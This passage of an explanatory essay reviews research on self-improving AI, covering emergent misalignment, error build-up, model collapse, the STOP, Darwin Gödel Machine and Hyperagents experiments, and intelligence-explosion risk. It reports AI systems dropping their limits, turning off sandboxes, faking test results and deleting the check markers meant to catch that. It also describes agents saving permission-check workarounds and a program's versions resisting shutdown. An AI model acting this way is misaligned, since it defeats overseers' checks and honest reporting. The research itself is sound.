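Other training data has a stronger effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that four models with different initial training all became misaligned after narrow training on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. They included one that had behaved much better than the others before this training.

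In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute some researchers' view that the harmful training makes a model adopt an evil persona. Before the training, they measured how close 822 prompts were to the training data in the model's internal representation. After it, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning advice into code, cut the effect by about half. Developers might therefore be able to predict where a change will do damage and test there first.

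The remedies are also less certain than they first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to cure a misaligned model with only 40 examples of good financial advice, and the cure seemed to last through further bad training. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and most of this effect disappeared when the researchers matched their lengths. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews other remedies and notes that some only hide the behaviour, which returns with particular prompts.

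Emergent misalignment is thus real, but less general than the first reports suggested. It is also weak evidence for Algernon's Law, since training on good code did not cause it. It does show that narrow training can change behaviour far outside its subject, as Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking also showed. A system that trained itself on its own careless work might run this risk without any evaluator noticing.

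### Why large improvements keep coming

If every improvement to AI had a comparably large drawback, the field could hardly have progressed as it has. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of efficiency growth implies that the computing power language models need to reach the same performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year. Some of these gains may have had drawbacks that benchmarks missed, but if the drawbacks had fully offset the gains for years, so many people would not find newer models more useful.

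AI differs from the brain in two ways that help to explain this. Training searches thoroughly for good weights, but people have spent only a few decades searching for better architectures and training methods, and probably have many easy gains left to find. Developers can also train a new model from scratch with an improved method, so that every weight adjusts to the change. Editing a finished model leaves most weights tuned to the model as it was before the edit.

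An AI improving itself would therefore probably risk less hidden damage by training a successor from scratch than by adjusting its own weights, though starting from scratch would be much slower. Editing its harness would be quick and might do little damage at first, because training never tuned the harness. As the AI searched more thoroughly for better harnesses and training methods, fewer improvements without drawbacks would remain, and it should become more suspicious of any further improvement that seemed easy.

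## How errors build up over many rounds of self-change

A self-improving system makes many changes, and each version inherits the faults of the one before, so hidden damage can build up even if each careful change does little. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting fault that nobody notices. The chance of having no such fault after 100 changes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 500 changes it is below 1%. If each change also makes the system 1% better, its ability grows 2.7-fold over the first 100 changes and 145-fold over 500, so the same process that makes the system more capable also makes it more likely to contain a hidden fault.

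In this example the faults simply add up, to an average of five after 500 changes. They would compound if they damaged the part of the system that proposes and checks changes. If each existing fault raised the average number of new faults per change by another 0.01, the system would have about 144 faults on average after 500 changes. The build-up of unnoticed bugs that Yampolskiy describes could follow this pattern. Real faults aren't independent, and a later change may remove an old fault by luck, so these figures only show how quickly small risks can grow.

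### An agent that settles for almost the best

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can modify itself freely without getting worse if it always finds the best action and judges every change by its current goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked what happens to agents that fall slightly short of these conditions. Their paper uses the same model, in which the agent scores between 0 and 1 at each step and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later scores.

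They study four flaws. For each one, the table gives the most future value the agent could lose by step t, and the amount of that loss when γ is 0.9 and the size of the flaw, ε (epsilon), is 0.01. With this γ, a perfect future has a value of 10.

| Flaw | Largest loss at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices: the agent's plan is worth up to ε less than the best plan | ε/γ^(t−1), up to a limit of 1/(1−γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
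| Wrong goals: it misjudges the value of each moment by up to ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs: its probabilities are off by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | About 1.7 at every step |
| Impatience: it discounts the future too heavily | Depends on the correct and incorrect discount factors | The same at every step |

Only imperfect choices can do exponentially growing damage, because the agent discounts future losses. At the start, it gives a loss 66 steps away about a thousandth of the weight of an immediate loss. It could therefore replace itself with a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and then does nothing forever. Judged from the start, the resulting loss is slightly less than 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error, but judged from step 67 it is total.

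An agent that can't modify itself avoids this trap because at step 67 it still chooses with the procedure it used at step 1, which the self-modifying agent has already replaced. The unmodified agent would lose 10 by doing nothing at that step, far more than its margin of error allows.

An agent with wrong goals, wrong beliefs or too little patience still makes the best choice by its own slightly mistaken standard. It therefore rejects any change that would make it worse by that standard, so its mistake persists without growing. But if an agent has several flaws, any imperfection in its choices can bring back the exponential decline in the worst case.

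Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. If γ is 0.5, the largest possible loss doubles at every step. This doesn't matter to someone who really cares that little about the future, since the total loss as judged from the start never exceeds ε. But designers may discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. The agent may then fail them at a time they care about.

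Tětek and colleagues prove a worst-case result, and they say that not every such agent will do this badly. Their agent can rewrite itself completely at any step, its goals neither reward nor punish self-modification, and no person can correct it. They also assume only a fixed limit on the size of the error, whereas real errors vary and may partly cancel. They leave open whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to change itself. In their model this knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would contain errors too.

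The result matters because no real system chooses perfectly. A system that adopts a change because it looks good enough, without working out its long-term effects, has the only flaw that can grow over repeated self-changes. In practice, the easiest assumption to change is that nobody corrects the agent.

### What it costs to check a change

Testing each new version is the obvious way to keep faults out, but it is expensive when the differences are small. Suppose a chess program has modified itself and plays against its old version. Ignoring draws, the measured win rate after n games has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. At the usual 95% level, the result has to differ from 50% by 1.96 standard errors, so detecting an advantage of d takes

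n = (0.98/d)² games.

It takes about 380 games to tell a 55% win rate from 50%, about 9,600 to tell 51% from 50%, and about 38,400 to tell 50.5% from 50%. A version that truly wins 51% of its games would still pass a 9,600-game test only about half the time, because its measured rate is as likely to fall below 51% as above. The test would need about 19,600 games to give that version an 80% chance of passing.

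Halving the size of an improvement therefore quadruples the amount of testing needed to confirm it. If improvements shrink as the easy ones run out, each takes longer to verify than the one before. This lengthens the generation time, which would need to stay short for an intelligence explosion.

A win rate is also an average, so it can hide rare faults. To be 95% confident that a fault appears less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need to see about 3,000 uses without a failure. For less than once in a million, they need about three million. Many faults appear only in particular combinations of circumstances, and a program with 30 on/off settings has more than a billion combinations. Yampolskiy adds that a gain in some areas always means a loss in others. If he is right, testing a program only on chess will miss any losses elsewhere.

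A system trying to improve quickly has a good reason to skip most of this, because careless testing can produce faster progress. Suppose half of all proposed changes raise the win rate by one percentage point and the other half lower it by one. A careful program plays 19,600 games to test each change. A hasty program plays 100 and keeps whichever version wins more of them, so it accepts about 58% of the good changes and 42% of the bad ones. But it can test 196 changes in the time the careful program takes to test one. In that time, the hasty program gains about 15 points on average, and the careful program gains 0.4.

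The hasty program has also accepted 98 changes to make those gains, or about six for every point of progress, whereas the careful program accepts about one. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of carrying a hidden fault, the hasty program again has only a 37% chance of having no hidden faults. Longer matches wouldn't reveal a fault that has no effect on chess, but they would keep out unhelpful changes and any such faults they carry. A system that is racing a rival, or expects someone to shut it down soon, has even more reason to accept this risk.

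### Training on self-made data

Language models can accumulate errors through their training data as well as their code. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in *Nature*. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the paper as finding that the rarest parts of the original data disappear when models train indiscriminately on other models' output.

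Sampling is one cause. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain rare word, and the next model learns only from 1,000 sentences that the present model wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. In that case the next model never learns it, and later models can't recover it from their predecessors' output. A word that appears in one sentence in 100 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being lost this way.

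Real training sets are large enough that sampling alone won't remove common knowledge, but models also make errors when they learn. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists four sources of error in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. One of them, truncation error, comes from cutting an ideal procedure short and can by itself make successive generations drift away from the real data.

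Two remedies are to keep using real data and to filter the synthetic data. *Technohybridism* cites a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which found that models can avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a simulation in which models remained stable when 90% of the data in each round was fresh. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) proposes a neural network that filters each generation's training data.

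Fresh data limits how far errors build up. If a share α of the data in each round is fresh and the model learns the mixture exactly, any error it began with is multiplied by 1 − α every round. With 10% fresh data, about a tenth of that error remains after 22 rounds. In practice, each round also adds random error. If this has variance σ², the model's average squared error levels off at about 5.3σ² with 10% fresh data. With no fresh data, it grows by σ² every round and reaches 1,000σ² after 1,000 rounds.

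*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but it also cites a proof that enough real data keeps training stable. These findings may be compatible, because researchers use "collapse" for different things. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes work by Dohmatob and colleagues, which found that a tiny amount of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Such a model could stay stable across generations yet be worse than it would have been with clean data. For a self-improving system, this kind of stall is much less serious than a steady loss of ability.

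Researchers also disagree about whether the share of real data can safely fall to zero. That depends partly on how fast it falls. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the initial error remains after 99 rounds. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the initial error never goes away. For the total error to disappear, the new errors added in each round must also shrink, for example because the training sets keep growing. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a November 2026 paper, *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes*, which gives a criterion for a very simple case, repeatedly estimating a bell curve. Nobody has shown that such a criterion carries over to large language models.

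### Can a closed loop improve at all?

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) uses model collapse to argue against an intelligence explosion. A system that improved itself without people would rely more and more on data it had made, so α would approach zero. Its output would lose variety, and its picture of the world would drift at random because nothing would correct it. Zenil also cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which states that processing data can't add information about their source. A model that learns only from its own output therefore can't gain information about the world, and Zenil concludes that it can't become more intelligent.

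The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because ability also depends on computation. The rules of Go contain all the information needed to play perfectly, yet AlphaGo Zero became far stronger by playing against itself. Zenil exempts such cases because the rules determine exactly who won. He argues that language, reasoning and the physical world have no such perfect evaluator, that a learned evaluator would itself collapse, and that a model would exploit a simple fixed one.

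A later revision of his paper makes a narrower claim. It allows the share of real data to vanish as long as the total amount of correction doesn't, and acknowledges that computing can reveal what the data already implied. In one experiment, programs received the first 16 bits of a sequence that followed a hidden rule and predicted the next 64. A program that searched a large set of possible rules got 75% of the bits right, while a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits got 54%.

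Another experiment compared closed and open loops. Programs tried to work out 48 hidden rules, starting with eight bits from each and adding one bit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, a program added its own prediction as if it were a fact. In the open loops, it received the true value of one bit, chosen either at random or because the program was least certain about it.

| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Rules identified |
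|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 1 of 48 |
| The true value of a random bit | 99% | 42 of 48 |
| The true value of the most uncertain bit | 100% | 48 of 48 |

All three kinds of program always agreed with the evidence they had accepted, so this agreement couldn't show whether they were making progress. Programs given 14 extra facts predictably did better than programs given none, and the rules were tiny compared with anything a language model has to learn. So the experiment is good evidence that a system can't detect this failure by checking its own consistency, but weaker evidence about what a larger closed system could achieve.

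Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, is more optimistic. Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines a sealed system containing an agent that learns, and an observer outside who can judge the agent but can't send anything in. He argues that the agent can master any ability if three conditions hold:

- Feedback: the system contains a signal that tells the agent how well it is doing, and this signal keeps matching what the observer wants.
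- Coverage: the agent keeps generating experience that is broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- Scale: the agent has enough computing power and memory.

Schaul expects the problem of scale to be temporary if computing power keeps growing, but more computing power won't remove the need for coverage and good feedback. Good feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, because the agent may never try the best behaviour, even if the critic would rank it first. Feedback is harder still to get right, because reinforcement learning can use correct feedback to improve an agent's behaviour but can't correct the feedback itself. If the feedback starts to reward the wrong thing, nothing inside the sealed system will reveal it.

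Schaul's example is a system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem. The agent writes proofs, a proof checker verifies them, and the agent earns a point for each new theorem. It can also invent smaller theorems to use in later proofs, so its knowledge keeps growing. Schaul admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty, because the checker provides reliable feedback. For language in general, he found no existing training method good enough. People's judgements match what people want, but using them would mean the system was no longer closed to outside input. A reward model trained on those judgements can stay inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit it.

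Schaul suggests having the agent play many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own scoring rule, so that no single score has to capture everything the observer wants. A separate critic would only have to decide which games were worth playing, and it could do so after seeing their effects. This makes the evaluator's job easier, but it still depends on the critic continuing to judge correctly. Schaul says that people building a superhuman AI should check it continually instead of trusting a sealed system.

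Schaul and Zenil disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by "closed". Schaul's sealed system includes the proof checker. In the revised paper, Zenil doesn't count a system with a sound proof checker as closed, because the checker's verdict doesn't depend on the model's own estimates. Both allow improvement without new human data when a reliable judge exists, and both doubt that present methods provide one for open-ended work. The survey by Chen and colleagues supports this view, finding that self-training works in areas such as code and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and gets worse where they can't.

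### Why the remedy comes from outside

An outside check can limit the total error even if it misses many faults. The system described earlier gains one hidden fault per 100 changes on average. If an independent audit after every 100 changes repairs 90% of the faults, the average number never rises above about 1.1, however long the system runs. An audit that repairs only 10% keeps the average below 10. Fresh data limits the error in a model in the same way, by removing a fraction of it every round.

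If faults compound, a weak audit won't contain them. In the earlier example, where each fault made new ones more likely, an audit that repairs 90% of faults keeps the average number of faults below about 2.4. But an audit that repairs less than 63% lets the number grow without limit, because new faults appear faster than it removes them. Audits must also be able to find every kind of fault that matters, since any kind they always miss will accumulate as if there were no audit.

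Self-review is a poor substitute because a system tends to miss its own mistakes. In a study described by Chen and colleagues, nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and moved the text towards the reviser's usual way of writing instead of correcting the draft's errors. An AI that reviewed its own changes could likewise bring each version closer to its own habits without making it more correct.

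Another model may not be independent enough to serve as the judge either. Zenil's revised paper tested 26 language models on simple number sequences and measured how their predictions departed from any mixture of the possible rules. The departures correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and 0.29 between models from different ones. Zenil calls this comparison exploratory because he chose it after an earlier one had found no family effect. If the pattern holds, a successor's closest relatives would be its worst judges, although they would be the easiest for a self-improving system to run.

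The best check depends on the type of fault. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, a physical experiment can refute a prediction, and a person can notice that a system no longer does what its makers wanted. All of these checks can fail, and each takes time, so a system trying to improve quickly might skip some of them. Some tests will also become too easy as the system improves, so somebody has to replace them. Zenil thinks keeping the tests independent of the system may be harder than finding new improvements.

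## What programs that rewrite themselves have done

Since 2023, researchers have built programs that use a language model to rewrite their own code. In most of these experiments, the model's weights stay fixed and the program edits only its harness, the code around the model. Changes are kept or discarded based on test scores rather than proofs.

### Rewriting the code around a model

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program they called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is itself a program, so they ran it on its own code. To score each new improver, they gave it a test problem and measured how good its solutions were.

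The problem was to predict labels for strings of ten bits. Each label indicates whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones, but some labels are wrong. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score started at 61% and rose over the next three rounds. Many of GPT-4's proposals were standard search methods, such as keeping a list of the best attempts so far and refining each one. One improved version also beat the original improver on five problems that weren't used to select it. The score rose from 21% to 75% on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with many conditions to satisfy at once, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about where to place facilities.

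With weaker models the average score fell. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. One method GPT-3.5 produced was to replace random pieces of text in a program, with a small chance of changing each line. This did little harm to short solutions but damaged the improver, which was longer. In other runs the process selected improvers that still ran but returned every program unchanged, so they could no longer improve anything, including themselves.

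Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a coding agent. The agent can edit its own tools, prompts and working procedure. It can't edit the language model or the process that decides which agents to keep. The system begins with one simple agent and then works in rounds:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants.
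2. A separate model reads the record of a task that this agent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software, took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% for the first agent to 50% for the best one. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to select agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, which is to be expected when a system picks the highest-scoring of many agents, because part of that score is luck.

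The changes were ordinary engineering. The first agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, while later ones could replace a single passage. Some made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. Many of these changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used. It solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one. However, the harness that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added only about one percentage point when Claude models replaced o3-mini. That harness had probably adapted to o3-mini's weaknesses.

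People wrote the procedure that proposes improvements in the second step, and it never changes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable in *Hyperagents*, so a hyperagent can rewrite the part that proposes improvements as well as the part that does the tasks. The tasks and scoring stay fixed, and in the main experiments so does the rule for choosing parents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

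The extra freedom mattered more outside programming. One task was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The best hyperagents predicted correctly for about 71% of new papers, compared with 63% for a reviewing program that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero in most runs, and 59% after the researchers rewrote its instructions for the task by hand. The gap between 59% and 71% was not statistically significant, so the hyperagents may have done no better than the older system customised by hand.

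In another task the agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on walking, then had to get the robot's body as high off the ground as possible. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always produced a robot that jumped, while those from the hand-customised system often produced one that only stood tall.

### Broken copies and disabled checks

Only 51.3% of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could still edit code. The rest could neither do their tasks nor modify themselves. This did little harm because their parents remained in the archive. If an agent edited its only copy and faced the same risk each time, it would have about a 1 in 800 chance of still being able to edit code after ten edits.

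Other changes left the program working but removed limits on it. Zelikman and colleagues at first wrote limits on the number of model calls into the improver's instructions. Later versions often dropped those lines as a simplification. Programs that ignored the limits also scored better, so the improver selected them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

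They also checked how often the models would turn off a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do. GPT-4 proposed code that did so in 0.42% of 10,000 attempts, and GPT-3.5 in 0.12%. A written warning against it did not lower the rates, which were 0.46% and 0.17%, though these increases could be due to chance. The comments in the code usually gave efficiency as the reason.

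Some false gains came from bugs. One improver achieved an "accuracy" of over 1,000% because its solution returned predictions in a different arrangement than the scoring code expected. If predictions arrive as a column and the correct answers as a row, for example, the software compares every prediction with every answer. With 100 yes-or-no questions, that makes 10,000 comparisons, and random guesses would score about 5,000%.

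The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clearer case of cheating. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case, it wrote that six tests had all passed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the system the task of fixing this fault. They inserted special markers into the record whenever an agent used a tool, so markers in the model's own text would show that it was imitating a tool.

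One agent made the model invent test results less often, without tampering with the check, and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers the check relied on, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent test results, but the check no longer detected them. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see that code.

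The researchers inspected the changes made in the main coding runs and found no such cheating. The model that proposed improvements had access to the official tests, so an agent might have acquired ready-made answers. Inspecting changes this way is practical for 80 agents but would be much harder for thousands.

### Training a model without people

Changing the harness can improve a system only to a limited extent if the model stays fixed. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that changes the model's weights instead. It ran the later stage of training for a language model with 30 billion parameters, over four rounds and several weeks, with no person involved. The system chose the training data and methods, started the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. Earlier public demonstrations of automated machine-learning research had used models of about 124 million parameters.

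The same system has also trained models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. These runs show that it can complete the process at that size, but not how well, because there was no public human result to compare them with.

The problem was again the score. Pu and colleagues cite this work as a case in which the scores used during development stopped reflecting the ability they were meant to measure. An automated researcher that relied only on those scores would keep accepting changes that no longer helped.

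The score is even less reliable when a model reviews its own work. Pu and colleagues describe *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, by Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in which code-writing models were repeatedly trained on their own output. The models' reviews became more favourable while the code got worse. Model collapse alone could make the code worse, but here the reviewer deteriorated too, so the system's own figures showed progress. Pu and colleagues also cite work in which a model that invented problems and a model that solved them increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

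### Damage that builds up with experience

Many agents now change without editing their code or weights, by saving notes about earlier tasks, instructions for similar ones, and tools they have written. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this "misevolution" when it causes unintended harm. They found that safety training became less effective as agents accumulated memories, and that agents introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. Agents built on the best models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also affected.

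This can happen without an attacker. Gong and colleagues point out that an agent may save a successful method without the conditions that made it safe. In their example, a coding agent gets round a permission check to finish one job and then saves the workaround as a general repair skill. The agent can then use that skill in later tasks without any record of why it was acceptable the first time. If the system also trains a new model on the results, the model may learn the habit, and deleting the saved skill won't remove the habit from the model.

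Even harmless skills can cause problems as they accumulate. *Library Drift* (2026), by another group led by a researcher named Zhang, studied agents that keep adding to their collections of skills. According to Pu and colleagues, as the collections grew, the agents had more trouble finding the right skill and performed worse. Pu and colleagues also describe related problems in other systems. Edits to a shared prompt can help with recent tasks but interfere with earlier ones. Two similar requests may need conflicting procedures, and the agent may retrieve the wrong one. Some agents write useful instructions for themselves and then fail to look them up or follow them.

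Security flaws can last in the same way, as Roesner and Kohno (2026) found when they contaminated the tests that Hyperagents used.

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift directly. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, work on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering, with up to 20 cycles of improvement on each. Their drift index combines changes in the meaning, wording, format and statistical pattern of the output. A run stopped if the index passed a threshold they had set using a few trial tasks.

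Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness. The model never broke the researchers' rules in programming or mathematics, but it broke them 170 times in truthfulness, more than half the time by making something up. A plausible reason is that a program can check code and arithmetic, whereas a fluent false answer may look like an improvement.

This experiment provides limited evidence about self-modification. The cycles ran separately on each task, so they provide little evidence about changes that a system carries from one task to the next. The index measures how much the output changes, and an answer can change a great deal without any change in the model's goals. The paper's figures also call for some caution, because it reports the share of tasks that settled down within 20 cycles as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

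Better tests could catch some of this damage. Pu and colleagues describe TeSearch, a method that searches for small sets of tests that detect changes in behaviour well. On one coding agent, the project's ordinary tests caught 25.3% of the edits that altered its behaviour. The TeSearch tests caught 59.9% and wrongly rejected 4% of the edits that left its behaviour unchanged. They still missed about two in five of the edits that altered behaviour, though not every such change is harmful.

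### Better at improving, or only better at the task?

A higher score on programming tasks doesn't show that a system has become better at improving itself. To show that, researchers would have to compare the original improver with the changed one, giving both the same starting program and budget.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to such a test, because its designers also ran versions with one feature removed:

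| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | New agents still able to edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% | – |
| Full system | 50% | 38% | 51.3% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% | 32.5% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23% | 14% | 32.5% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% | – |

When the starting agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. On Polyglot it rose by 14 points, compared with 24. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on improving the agent that made the changes. The full system's additional 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, together with its larger share of working agents, suggest that the better coding agents were also better at modifying themselves. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot gave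 similar results, so its score there was not due to chance.

The archive mattered even more than the improved improver. Without it, a bad change made every later change harder, and the system gained almost nothing. Always building on the current leader also did worse, because agents with low scores were sometimes the ancestors of the best ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes this further by guiding its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

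However, the full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while the version without an archive and the version whose improver stayed fixed cost about $10,000 each. Some of the 11 points may therefore reflect extra spending. Pu and colleagues cite a study of evolving harnesses in which the advantage over simple search could disappear when the two methods had similar feedback and computing power.

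*Hyperagents* contains the most direct test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards to a new task, marking solutions to mathematics-olympiad problems. They froze the improving part and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better marker. The original improver typically gained nothing, whereas those developed on the earlier tasks raised the score from 0 to 0.63. Moving only the improving part gave 0.62, and moving only the part that does the tasks gave 0.10. An improver from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine also gained nothing.

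So the hyperagents had learned something general about making improvements. Some had written code to track their scores across generations and begun to keep notes. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that a recent change had overcorrected, so that the agent now accepted 94% of papers, and it proposed stricter grounds for rejection.

The size of the gain is misleading. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, not because the model couldn't mark mathematics. An improver that had learned to check the format first would achieve much of the rise to 0.63 without improving the marking. The experiment shows that experienced hyperagents are better at getting a new agent to work, but it is weaker evidence that they are better at improving one that already works.

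### Where the gains level off

A longer experiment supports this reading. The researchers ran hyperagents on the marking task for 200 rounds and let them keep editing their improving part. Those with earlier experience improved faster at first and reached 0.64, while those that began from nothing reached 0.61, a difference that could be chance. The 0.64 is also barely above what the frozen improver achieved in 50 attempts, although the maximum possible score was 1.

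When the researchers began with a stronger marking program that people had designed, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The average size of its errors fell only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other experiments show a similar slowdown. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the version with a fixed improver made most of its gains early. But the full system was still improving late in its 80 rounds, and nobody knows how much further it would have gone. Sahoo and colleagues found that the first cycles brought the most improvement for the least drift, and suggested stopping after five to seven cycles.

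None of these systems shows the sustained acceleration that an intelligence explosion needs. The most likely reason is that their language model is fixed, which limits how good the proposals can be. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's original harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20%. In the evolved harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any further self-modification. Better models and better harnesses may therefore make each other more useful.

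A system that could both revise its procedures and train its model might keep improving for longer. Pu and colleagues describe one, called MASS, that alternates between the two, then uses the new model to do the tasks, propose the next changes and judge them. It ran for two cycles, too few to tell whether the gains would grow or shrink.

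## Whether a self-damaging system is less dangerous

Many of the changes that self-rewriting programs made to themselves broke them. If more powerful systems turn out to be as fragile, a machine that modified itself recklessly might ruin itself before it could do much harm. Whether this makes people safer depends on how a fast rise in ability would endanger them, and on what a damaged system can still do.

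### Why a fast rise would be dangerous

Growth can be dangerous without approaching a mathematical singularity. In his Forethought paper, Ord gives four reasons to worry about AI that merely speeds up its own development.

Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. AI can run experiments on new models day and night, but the people deciding how a company or country should respond would still need time to think. AI could also help with safety research, which might not fall far behind if companies gave it enough computing power.

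A single AI with the wrong goals could also deliberately corrupt every later one. It would have to know how to give a successor the goals it wanted, which Salib expects AIs to learn last. But later AIs can inherit faults that nobody meant to pass on, as happened with the insecure instruction in Hyperagents.

Ord's other two reasons are that each new model would be a bigger jump and that the leader would pull further ahead. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and has a rival three months behind. If progress at both becomes ten times faster, each release brings as much improvement as 40 months used to, and the rival's three-month lag amounts to 30 months of progress at the old pace. People would have little chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable models before much more capable ones arrived. The leader would also be more likely to end up with all the power.

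On 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues gave a similar warning. The group includes Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They fear that abilities will arrive faster than society can adapt, that people will lose control of automated research, and that a modest lead will become a decisive one. Even the prospect of such a lead could provoke an international conflict. According to Jeong (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, they also warn that loss of control could, in the extreme case, lead to human extinction.

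Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August its AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The less closely people supervise this work, the fewer chances they have to notice a bad change.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a year's worth of advances happens in weeks, as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. The paper says an explosion is far from certain. Scarce computing power, long training runs, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could all prevent one. It still calls on governments to prepare, because once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". This is a sound reason to prepare even if an explosion is unlikely, provided the preparations don't cost too much.

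Some people who expected a slower transition have also become more worried. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

### How a self-improver might disable itself

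A system that made itself inert would pose none of these dangers. Wireheading might have this effect if the system gave itself the maximum reward and then had no reason to do anything else. Some improvers in the STOP experiment also became harmless, because they returned every program unchanged.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, describes two more ways a self-improving program could fail. A program that edits its own code while running may crash if it changes the lines it is executing. It can avoid this by editing a copy, but then it has to restart as the new version or run both versions at once. If both run, the old version may try to shut the new one down because it works badly, and the new one may resist. The old version might also resist being switched off when the new one works well. Turchin warns that a struggle between two capable versions could spread to the outside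 world, so this kind of failure would not necessarily protect anyone.

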